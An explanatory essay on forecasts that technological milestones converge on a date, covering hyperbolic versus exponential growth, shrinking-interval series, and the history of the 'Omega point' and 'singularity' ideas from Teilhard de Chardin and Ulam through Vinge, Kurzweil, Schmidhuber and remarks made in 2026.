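# Forecasts that technological milestones will converge on one date, and the history of the singularity idea

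## What it means for milestones to converge on a date

Some forecasters hold that the major steps in history have come faster and faster. They assign dates to milestones, which are events they count as major steps, such as the invention of writing, the steam engine or the World Wide Web. The convergence date is when the intervals between milestones would shrink to zero if the trend continued, and forecasters mostly place it between 2025 and 2050. Many of them also expect a technological singularity at about that time, meaning a point after which technical change is too fast or too strange to foresee, usually because machines smarter than people drive it.

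*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" found in the literature, including accelerating change, the appearance of superhuman intelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the turning point of an S-shaped curve. "Convergence" also has more than one meaning. It covers three claims that require different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

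### Three claims under one word

In one version of the claim, the forecaster lists milestones, measures the interval between each and the next, and finds that the intervals shrink toward zero at a date that can be calculated. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the intervals between notable events as "apparently converging to zero within the next few decades". Because the evidence is a list of milestones, the result depends heavily on who chose them.

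A different claim is that a growth curve reaches infinity on a certain date. The forecaster fits the curve to a measured quantity, without having to pick milestones. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did this for world population in 1960.

The remaining claim is that the milestones share a cause. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion. If it happened, inventions that people would otherwise have made over centuries might arrive within a few years of each other. The argument doesn't give a date, which has to come from a separate forecast of when such a machine will exist. It also doesn't require progress to accelerate beforehand. Sandberg formalised a sketch by the AI theorist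 Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises linearly. The machines look uniformly stupid for a long time, and their steady progress seems sudden when they cross the narrow range of human ability.

Forecasters often take the date from a list of milestones and the explanation from I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Either can be wrong even if the other is right. An intelligence explosion could still be possible if the milestones were badly chosen, and perfectly regular intervals between them would not show that they lead to machine intelligence.

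### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Whether a trend has an end date depends on the kind of growth. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and at first grows by 2% a year.

In exponential growth, the yearly increase is proportional to x, here 0.02x, and the doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the increase is proportional to the square of x, here 0.02x², so doubling x quadruples the increase. The solution is x = 50/(50 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. Logistic growth begins much like an exponential but slows as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, the yearly increase is 0.025x(1 − x/5).

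| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.02 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value | 2.33 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 3.76 |
| 200 | 54.60 | no value | 4.87 |

Only the hyperbolic column has a finite-time singularity, a date at which its formula divides by zero, and here that date is year 50. The exponential column grows without limit but has a finite value in every year. People who speak of "exponential progress towards the singularity" are therefore attaching a date to a curve that has none. At year 10, the three columns are within 3% of each other, so a forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell which curve history was following.

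The hyperbola belongs to a family of models, covered in Sandberg's review, in which a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to x^φ. If φ is below 1, x grows more slowly than exponentially; if φ is 1, it grows exponentially; and if φ is above 1, it reaches infinity in finite time. The date is very sensitive to φ. If x starts out growing at 2% a year, it reaches infinity after 50 years when φ is 2, 100 years when φ is 1.5, and 500 years when φ is 1.1.

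Growth can also speed up for ever and still have no end date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. The growth is superexponential because the doubling time keeps falling, but the quantity is finite at every date. Rising growth rates rule out a plain exponential over the period observed. To get a convergence date, a forecaster also needs to show that the rates rise fast enough for the quantity to become infinite in a finite time.

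### How shrinking intervals add up to a date

Infinitely many intervals can fit into a finite time, provided they shrink fast enough. Suppose the next milestone is d years away and each later interval is r times the one before it, with r between 0 and 1. The wait for all of them together is

S = d + dr + dr² + dr³ + …

Multiplying both sides by r gives

rS = dr + dr² + dr³ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − rS = d, and so S = d/(1 − r).

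Suppose the first interval is d = 25 years and each later interval is r = 1/2 as long as the one before it. The intervals are then 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 years, and so on. The milestones fall at years 25, 37.5, 43.75, 46.875 and so on, converging on year 25/(1 − 1/2) = 50. Schmidhuber's series for computing has these values and starts with the World Wide Web in 1990, so it converges on 2040.

The ratio matters as much as the first interval. If d stays at 25 years, a ratio of 0.4 puts the convergence date about 42 years away, 0.6 puts it 62.5 years away, and 0.9 puts it 250 years away. It also matters whether the ratio stays constant. Forethought points out that intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero but have no finite sum. With a first interval of 25 years, they run 25, 12.5, 8.3, 6.25 and so on. The thousandth milestone comes after about 187 years, and more always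 follow. The halving series converges on a date 50 years away, but its first two intervals are the same, so they can't show which series the milestones follow. Even the third interval differs by only about two years.

The formula and the pattern also appear outside technology. A study of evolution in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) applied the same law to the major leaps in fossil lineages, including horses, rodents and primates, and wrote it as T_n = T_c + (T_0 − T_c)g^(−n). Here T_n is the date of the nth event, T_c is the date of convergence, and g (equal to 1/r) is the factor by which the remaining time shrinks at each step. Each lineage had its own T_c. The law also has a mirror-image form, in which the intervals lengthen after T_c.

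Some models include a reason for the intervals to shrink. Forethought describes one that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, computers double in speed every two years until AI systems take over the research that produces the doublings. Each doubling then also doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the wait for the next. The waits are 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which add up to 4 years. Solomonoff's model therefore combines a common cause with shrinking intervals, but it assumes that only research speed limits how quickly new chips appear.

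### Halving intervals and hyperbolic growth are one pattern

The hyperbolic column in the table reaches 2 at year 25, 4 at year 37.5, and 8 at year 43.75. These are the dates of the halving series. Anyone who counts a milestone each time a hyperbolic quantity doubles will find that each interval between milestones is half the one before.

If the time left before the date halves with each milestone, then after n milestones the time left is τ = τ₀/2ⁿ, where τ₀ is the time left at the start, and so n = ln(τ₀/τ)/ln 2. With τ in years, milestones therefore arrive at a rate of 1/(τ ln 2), or about 1.44/τ, per year. Because this rate is proportional to 1/τ, it grows hyperbolically as the date approaches.

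In practice, forecasters estimate the rate more crudely. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one by the number of years to the next event. For a halving series, this gives 2/τ at each milestone, because the next interval is half of the time left, τ. Korotayev's fit to one well-known list gave 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year, so the milestones on that list very nearly follow a halving series. With 2.054 rounded to 2, the formula implies about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29.

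In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto show that when milestones arrive at a hyperbolic rate, their number rises only logarithmically as the date approaches. The time remaining halves about 33 times between ten billion years before the date and one year before it. Lists that span the history of the universe are therefore short, and a few doubtful entries make up a large share of such a list.

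Researchers disagree about whether the hyperbolas in milestones and in population reflect the same process. Korotayev (2022) compared the two formulas, which both give a date of 2027, and cited an observation that world population grew by about the same factor between each major transition in human history and the next. If that is right, the population curve would produce the shrinking intervals in the way the table does. Bellina and colleagues call it a mistake to equate the two, because the population hyperbola describes the number of people, while the milestone hyperbola describes a rate. A model in which people interact in pairs is enough to produce the population hyperbola. Their model for milestones lets every combination of existing things give rise to new ones. Different mechanisms can produce similar equations, so agreement between the two dates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

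### What a log-log plot does

On an ordinary chart of milestones from the first galaxies to the internet, almost all of them crowd together at the right-hand edge. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the stretch from ten billion years ago to one billion takes up as much room as the stretch from a hundred years ago to ten. Milestones whose intervals shrink by a constant ratio appear evenly spaced.

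Forecasters use two kinds of logarithmic chart. In a semi-log plot, only the vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upwards. In a log-log plot, both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows the time left before the date, so hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line with a slope of −1.

A forecaster has to choose the date before drawing an axis of "time left before the date". In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) let a computer search for the best curve, but many different solutions fitted almost equally well. They then fixed the date by hand and looked for a straight line. For world population they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three captured the acceleration. A later date improved the fit for recent times and worsened it somewhat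 for early ones.

The choice of convergence date makes little difference on a logarithmic chart because moving it by 20 years shifts a million-year-old event by an invisible amount. Only the last few points shift noticeably, so the estimated date depends on them. Errors in dating the milestones are also hard to see. On an axis that runs from one year to ten billion, an event with a date wrong by a factor of two sits only 3% of the axis away from its proper place. A straight line on such a chart is good evidence that the intervals between milestones shrank roughly in proportion to the time left, but it does little to establish the year in which they converge.

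### Why infinity marks the limit of the model

The 50-year series becomes absurd if it is followed to its end. After the tenth milestone, 18 days remain, and after the twentieth, 25 minutes. The formula fits infinitely many more events into those 25 minutes, each supposedly on the scale of the World Wide Web. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible.

Physicists often meet such infinities and read them as a sign that an equation has left something out. OpenAI, in *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, proved that the equations for a fluid without internal friction can break down after a finite time even when the flow starts out smooth. Real water has friction and consists of molecules, and its speed never becomes infinite. Caltech's *Pushing the boundaries of fluid equations* compares this to a driving simulator in which a car goes from 50 miles an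 hour to 60 and then at once to infinity, which would mean the simulator was faulty. Johansen and Sornette give the example of a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised mathematics, the coin turns faster and faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin speeds up much as the equation predicts until air drag and contact with the table bring it to a stop.

Milestones may not converge on a date if there is a shortest possible interval between them. Suppose that in the 50-year series no milestone can follow another in less than a year. The first five arrive on schedule, the fifth at about year 48.4. After that they come once a year indefinitely, and nothing special happens at year 50. Forethought makes the same argument about AI systems that design their successors. If each round of design takes some minimum time, capability may grow enormously but cannot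 reach infinity at any date. Bellina and colleagues likewise find that their model has a singularity when they treat time as continuous, but not when it advances in fixed steps. They warn against using the fitted values for long-term prediction, because the two versions differ more as the date approaches.

A hyperbolic model can still be useful, because it can describe a long stretch of the past better than an exponential does. Forethought defends it on those grounds. But the model's date is then only the latest time by which the trend must have ended, and the trend can end much earlier. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1970, some 80 years before the singularity date that Johansen and Sornette calculated for population.

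## How the words "Omega point" and "singularity" came to name a date

Neither "Omega point" nor "singularity" originally named a date. "Omega point" comes from the philosophy of a French Jesuit, who placed it in the very distant future. "Singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary that gave no year. Later writers attached dates to both terms, and the meanings changed.

### Teilhard de Chardin's Omega point

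The Jesuit order would not let Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a priest and palaeontologist, publish his main works. In his best-known book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) argued that evolution rises towards consciousness. Matter had produced life, life had produced thought, and human thought now formed a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. Because the Earth is round, a growing population can't spread out for ever, so people's ideas meet and combine. He expected this to continue until all minds had a common centre, Omega, which he compared to the point where the radii of a sphere meet. His account describes persons converging and does not involve shrinking intervals between events.

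Teilhard de Chardin denied that minds would dissolve into Omega like a grain of salt. He argued that union makes the parts of a body or a society more distinct, so each mind would become more itself as it drew closer to the others. In his view, Omega had to be a separate centre around which minds gathered.

The argument then becomes theological. He wrote that Omega unites people through love, and that nobody can love something impersonal or something that will exist only in the far future. Omega must therefore already exist, and it must outlast the Earth, because otherwise everything that evolution had gathered would perish. He concluded that Omega is the last term in the series of evolution and also stands outside the series. Because this Omega already exists and is outside time, it cannot arrive on a future date such as 2040. The book's epilogue, *The Christian Phenomenon*, turns to the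 personal God of Christianity.

Teilhard de Chardin gave no date for the end of the process. Earlier groups of animals had lasted some 80 million years or more on average, so he considered humanity almost newborn and expected "an immense period" before the end. He thought evolution would speed up during that period but measured no rate, and he thought nobody could picture the final state. The biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote an introduction to the book, questioned whether that state would be final. He suggested treating Omega as a new form of organisation beyond which humans can't imagine, which is closer to later uses of "singularity" than Teilhard de Chardin's account is.

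Schmidhuber, who borrowed the name "Omega point" for his convergence date, traces it to 1916. Cowell's *Chronology* of Teilhard de Chardin's life dates his first writings to that year, including the essay "Cosmic Life". *The Cosmo-Mystic* quotes the essay as calling Christ "the term of even the natural evolution of living beings", so Teilhard already believed that evolution had a divine end point. But 1924 is a safer date for the word itself, because he used "Omega" that year in the essay "My Universe" and identified it with Christ.

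### Tipler's version, and the move to near dates

The physicist Frank Tipler turned the Omega point into a claim about cosmology, most fully in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He assumed that the universe will stop expanding and collapse to a single point. He argued that intelligent life will have spread throughout the universe by then and will compute faster and faster, completing infinitely many steps before the end. The arithmetic resembles that of the halving series, but Tipler needed the infinitely many steps to physically happen, because they would give the minds inside the collapsing universe unlimited experience.

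Tipler's Omega point is a physical state billions of years away, while Teilhard de Chardin's is a divine centre that already exists. Tipler's also depends on the universe eventually collapsing, which astronomers can look for evidence of. In 1998 they found that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, which counts against a collapse, though Tipler maintains that the laws of physics still require one. The cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in his review for *Nature*.

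Other writers placed the Omega point much nearer to the present. Schmidhuber used the letter Ω for a date around 2040. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, described the Omega point as a spiritual idea and the technological singularity as a technological one, then used Ω for both. He listed two dates for Ω, 2030 and 2045, taken from the singularity writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. He doubted these dates because he calculated that an internet growing at the assumed rate would need all the world's electricity by about 2062.

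The two traditions overlap. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Omega Point*, secular versions of Teilhard de Chardin's ideas are central to Kurzweil's transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The philosopher Eric Steinhart also finds much in common between the two men, including a period of rapid change in which humanity merges with its technology. But Steinhart places Teilhard de Chardin's final point after that period. Forecasters who write Ω beside 2040 or 2045 are using Teilhard de Chardin's term for a date that didn't come from him.

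### Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann

The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled that one of their conversations "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these made humanity seem to be "approaching some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

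Many later writers treat these words as von Neumann's own. Ulam did not put them in quotation marks, although he used quotation marks for a remark of von Neumann's in the previous sentence. This was not a printer's error, because the punctuation is the same in the draft that Ulam (1957) sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December. The word "singularity" may have been von Neumann's, or Ulam may have used it to sum up what they had both said.

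A few paragraphs later in the obituary, Ulam described von Neumann's habit of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation". This term also comes from the mathematics of functions, where it means extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. Ulam was evidently fond of such comparisons himself, which makes the second possibility more plausible.

In mathematics, "essential singularity" also has an exact meaning. A function behaves far more wildly near an essential singularity than near the kind of infinity found in a hyperbola, which mathematicians call a pole. For example, the function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, takes every value except zero infinitely often in any region around z = 0, however small. If either man meant the phrase technically, it suggests a breakdown of all regular behaviour more than growth to infinity. But "essential" may have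 been an ordinary adjective.

Ulam gave no date for the singularity and did not mention intelligent machines. He wrote only that progress gave the appearance of approaching a singularity. Later accounts turned this into a prediction. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), for example, states that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity. Von Neumann's own essay, *Can We Survive Technology* (1955), described "a rapidly maturing crisis" and named the year 1980, but his concern was that the Earth was too small and its states too unstable for the explosive power people would have by then. His warning was about weapons and politics, and it does not support a date at which machines outgrow people.

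### Good and Vinge bring in superhuman intelligence

Ulam had described a general acceleration, but I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion made a forecast about a particular invention. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build, within the twentieth century, a machine capable of starting such an explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview that appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is a short article he wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge also calls that article his first use in print. He wrote in it that people would "soon" create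 intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

The image came partly from Vinge's complaint that science-fiction writers could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between to slow progress. Eden's conclusion that the term comes from black holes and not from mathematics is fair for Vinge's article, but Ulam's "essential singularity" was in print 25 years earlier and has an obvious source in mathematics.

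A date came ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He was this exact because, as he acknowledged, another writer had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for thirty years. He named four ways in which it might happen:

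- Computers could become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large networks, together with their users, could "wake up".
- People could become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman.
- Biologists could improve the human brain.

The date rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three of these depend. It marked when a rising curve would cross a threshold, which did not require the curve to reach infinity. Anyone using this method has to specify the threshold, and experts disagreed widely about where it was. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap closes in 15 years and the larger one in 50, giving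 dates of 2007 and 2042. Vinge also thought that software would take longer than hardware, adding a delay that can't be estimated from hardware trends.

Vinge knew that he was changing the meaning of the word. He credited von Neumann with using it first, but thought that von Neumann had in mind "normal progress" rather than superhuman minds. Vinge considered those minds the essence of the singularity, and without them he expected only "a glut of technical riches". He also described a future in which the singularity fails to happen. In it, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s, computers are very powerful but nothing wakes up, and people remember the period as a golden age. Under Ulam's description, the acceleration before that golden age might have counted as a singularity. In *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview, Vinge called his own idea "very narrow" and explained that the name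 refers to the fact that nobody can know what lies beyond the point.

Other writers did not keep to Vinge's definition, so readers could find the word "singularity" used with a date but no agreed account of what would happen then. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, cited in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, credits Vinge with the idea but describes the singularity as a time when change is so fast that people can't keep up. By 1997, the writer Damien Broderick was describing it as an upheaval expected "around 2050, or maybe even 2030".

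### Kurzweil's redefinition

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life, culminating in a merger of people with their machines. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and set the date of the singularity at 2045.

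Unlike Vinge's singularity, Kurzweil's is a period, and superhuman AI is one part of a wider acceleration that includes genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Vinge thought the human era would end, while Kurzweil expected people to carry on in an enhanced form. Kurzweil also described life after the singularity in detail, although Vinge had chosen the word to convey that nobody could.

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. A different multiple would have given a different year, so the date depends on the level he chose, although the word "singularity" makes it sound like a property of the curve. No formula divides by zero in 2045, and Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, however extreme they looked to people living through them.

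Eden argues that mixing these two traditions has confused public debate. In one, AI systems surpass people and may threaten their survival, while in the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology and escape disease and ageing. Both are called "the singularity" and are often given the same date, so a reader who hears that it will come by 2045 can't tell which outcome to expect.

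### The competing definitions

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky divided writers on the singularity into three schools, and gave each a modest claim and a bolder one.

He placed Kurzweil in the accelerating-change school, which holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. The school's bolder claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when new inventions will arrive.

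The event-horizon school, whose main figure is Vinge, takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. It holds that minds smarter than people would make the future much stranger than most science fiction. Its bolder claim is that the future would be completely unpredictable once such minds exist, because a person would need to be as intelligent as they are to know what they would do.

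The intelligence-explosion school, which follows Good, holds that minds able to create better minds form a feedback loop. Its bolder claim is that the loop runs away because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement.

The modest claims can all be true at once, but the bold ones conflict. If nobody can predict anything once superhuman minds exist, a forecaster can't extend a smooth curve past their arrival and describe the decades that follow. A runaway loop would also bend the curve sharply upwards at a point not visible in the earlier data. Yudkowsky objected that people often combined the three into one story and used whichever part suited their argument at the time.

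The evidence for them differs too. Computing costs have fallen steadily for decades, which supports the claim of accelerating change. This trend provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion, because human engineers did most of the work behind it, and an explosion depends on what happens when machines do that work. The trend also counts somewhat against a prediction horizon, since people can forecast a trend that holds for decades. The best evidence for an explosion would be AI systems that made AI research faster, with each new generation speeding it up further. That could happen in a few laboratories while the rest of the economy grew at its usual rate.

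A limit to prediction is different again, because it concerns what forecasters know. It can exist without any acceleration, since people may fail to foresee a war even in a century when technology hardly changes. Superhuman ability also doesn't make everything unpredictable. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can't say what its next move will be but can be fairly sure of losing. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a contributor to an online debate about Vinge's essay made a similar point about ants, which can predict a little of what people do without understanding them. Superhuman minds might still compete for resources in ways that people could anticipate. This weakens the bold claim a good deal but doesn't refute the modest one, because people could predict a few simple facts about the future and still be wrong about most of it.

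Sandberg draws finer distinctions in his list of nine definitions. The last column of the table below gives an assessment of whether each meaning provides a date without a separate forecast.

| Meaning | What happens | Does it supply a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology and society change faster and faster | Not if the growth is exponential |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of better tools | No |
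| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems create still smarter ones | No |
| Superintelligence | Minds far above the human level appear | No |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasters can't see past a certain point | No, and the horizon may move as they learn more |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the old one | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection leads to a crisis | Only if someone fits a curve that reaches infinity |
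| Inflexion point | Change stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Yes, the midpoint of a fitted S-curve |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite | Yes, where the formula divides by zero |

Sandberg placed Teilhard de Chardin under "phase transition". Vinge and Kurzweil belong mainly in the upper half of the table, where none of the meanings gives a date, so both had to take theirs from trends in computing. The two meanings that do give a date are much less popular, and someone who puts the inflexion point at 2045 expects change to slow down afterwards.

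Eden thinks the idea is more coherent than such lists suggest, and that all careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity in human history. But Eden also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the first two and rejects the third. Chaisson measures evolution by the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. This figure is higher for living things than for galaxies, and higher still for machines. On that scale, superintelligence would be no more important than earlier steps. Someone can therefore accept the evidence for acceleration and expect machines to surpass people without seeing a reason to single out a date.

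### How people use the word in 2026

In 2026, several leaders of the AI industry began to use "singularity" to describe the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written in June 2025 that AI was already past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk also said that it had arrived. In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to January 1, 2026. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", a phrase that leaves its date open.

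Then, in a podcast released on December 6, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", about five months after saying that it was in one. The two remarks are consistent if he used the word in different senses. In July he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which fits the sense of accelerating change. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he was talking about models much smarter than people and about AI that improves itself, which are the concerns of Vinge and Good. A person can think that the acceleration is under way and that the superhuman minds are still to come.

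Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold and no set date, so no test could show either of Altman's remarks to be wrong. Altman said that he could make no confident prediction about 2029, and that governments would need to limit how far AI gets ahead of people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would create a prediction horizon, and that no law could prevent it. Altman now treats the horizon as something governments could postpone, in which case its date would depend partly on what they decide.

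## Series of shrinking intervals: Henry Adams and Jürgen Schmidhuber

Three milestones are enough to produce a convergence date. The forecaster measures the two intervals between them, g₁ and g₂, and assumes that every later interval shrinks by the same ratio, r = g₂/g₁. The next interval is then d = rg₂, and the intervals after the third milestone add up to d/(1 − r), which equals g₂²/(g₁ − g₂). For example, milestones in 1800, 1900 and 1950 have intervals of 100 and 50 years. The remaining intervals add up to 2,500/50 = 50 years, so the convergence date is 2000.

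With a fourth milestone, the forecaster can check whether the ratio is constant. Schmidhuber has published three series of this kind. A century earlier, the American historian Henry Adams used a different rule for shrinking the intervals.

### Adams and the square root

Adams dated his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Henry's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). In physical chemistry, ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. Adams proposed that human thought also passes abruptly from one phase to another. In the Religious Phase, people explained the world by unseen powers. The Mechanical Phase began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. An Electric Phase would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time thought carried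 light.

Adams assumed that thought moves in each phase at the square of its speed in the phase before. Each phase therefore lasts the square root of the number of years that the previous one lasted. The results depend on when the Mechanical Phase ended:

| Phase | Mechanical Phase ends in 1900 | Ends in 2000 | Ends in 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 300 years | 400 years | 270 years |
| Electric | 17.3 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 | 16.4 years, to 1886 |
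| Ethereal | 4.2 years, to 1921 | 4.5 years, to about 2025 | 4.1 years, to 1890 |

Adams gave the first two end dates himself. He wrote that the Ethereal Phase would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He reached 2025 by keeping the start at 1600 and extending the Mechanical Phase by a hundred years. He called the difference to the last term negligible. The last phase grows by only about four months, but its end moves by more than a century. He also suggested that a physicist might end the Mechanical Phase around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. He did not work out that case, which puts the limit of thought nearly two decades before he wrote the essay.

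Adams had little evidence for his square-root rule. He adopted the law of squares partly "for convenience" and left it to physicists to find a better formula. By his estimate, the power at society's disposal grew a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. That is an average of one doubling every ten years, which ordinary exponential growth would also give. Run backwards, the rule makes the Religious Phase 300² = 90,000 years long, close to the 100,000 years he thought most anthropologists would want as a minimum age for human thought. One more step back, which he did not take, makes the phase of animal instinct 8.1 billion years long, although the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old.

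The rule also gives different answers in different units. The square root of 300 years is 17.3 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. Thought reaches its limit in 1905 if we count in months and in 1978 if we count in decades. A halving rule doesn't have this problem, because half of 300 years and half of 3,600 months are the same length of time.

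Adams's intervals shrink toward one year, not zero. If the phases continued after 1921, they would last about 2.0 years, then 1.4, then 1.2, and new phases would eventually arrive about once a year forever. So 1921 is not a convergence date in the strict sense. Adams got an end date because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase.

Henry Adams was unsure what the end would look like. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of forces on a cosmic scale. Neither had happened by 1921 or by the end of 2025. He also named a milestone, a society that thinks in terms of ether. That prediction clearly failed, because physicists were already abandoning the ether by 1921. Brooks Adams wrote that his brother loved paradox but was "intensely serious" about this philosophy.

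### Schmidhuber's computing series

Schmidhuber noticed in 2003 that each major breakthrough in computing seemed to come about twice as fast as the one before. Schmidhuber listed four:

- In 1623, Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator.
- Between 1834 and 1840, Charles Babbage conceived a computer controlled by a program.
- Between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel laid the foundations of theoretical computer science and Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computers.
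- In 1990, Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web.

The intervals are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century. The next breakthrough should come in 2015, 25 years after the Web, and the series should converge on Ω, around 2040. An exact halving series ending in 2040 has steps at 1640, 1840, 1940 and 1990. Schickard's calculator fits worst, coming 17 years before its step.

The fit is good partly because Schmidhuber gives two of the four milestones a range of several years. The convergence date calculated from the last three milestones alone depends on which years are chosen from those ranges. With Babbage at 1834 and Gödel and Zuse at 1941, the intervals are 107 and 49 years and converge in 2031. With Babbage at 1840 and Gödel's paper at 1931, they are 91 and 59 years and converge in 2099. The midpoints of the ranges give 2055.

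Between 1941 and 1990, engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes, then with transistors, and then with chips that held many transistors. Schmidhuber considered this progress "rather predictable" and counted none of it as a milestone. Counting the transistor, from the late 1940s, would create an interval of about a decade followed by one of four decades, so the intervals would no longer shrink steadily.

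### Human history in lifetimes

Schmidhuber then extended the halving to all of human history, using a lifetime of 80 years as his unit. The first milestone comes 2⁹ = 512 lifetimes before Ω, the next 2⁸ = 256 lifetimes before, and so on. With Ω at 2040, the steps fall on these dates:

| Lifetimes before Ω | Years before Ω | Date | Main events he assigned to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (2⁹) | 40,960 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
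| 256 (2⁸) | 20,480 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 (2⁷) | 10,240 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, first permanent settlements |
| 64 (2⁶) | 5,120 | 3080 BC | First high civilisations, writing |
| 32 (2⁵) | 2,560 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy; major Asian religions |
| 16 (2⁴) | 1,280 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 (2³) | 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, ocean voyages, Western printing, Reformation |
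| 4 (2²) | 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 (2¹) | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 (2⁰) | 80 | 1960 | First commercial computers and spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| 1/4 | 20 | 2020 | Forecast: many computers with more raw power than a human brain |

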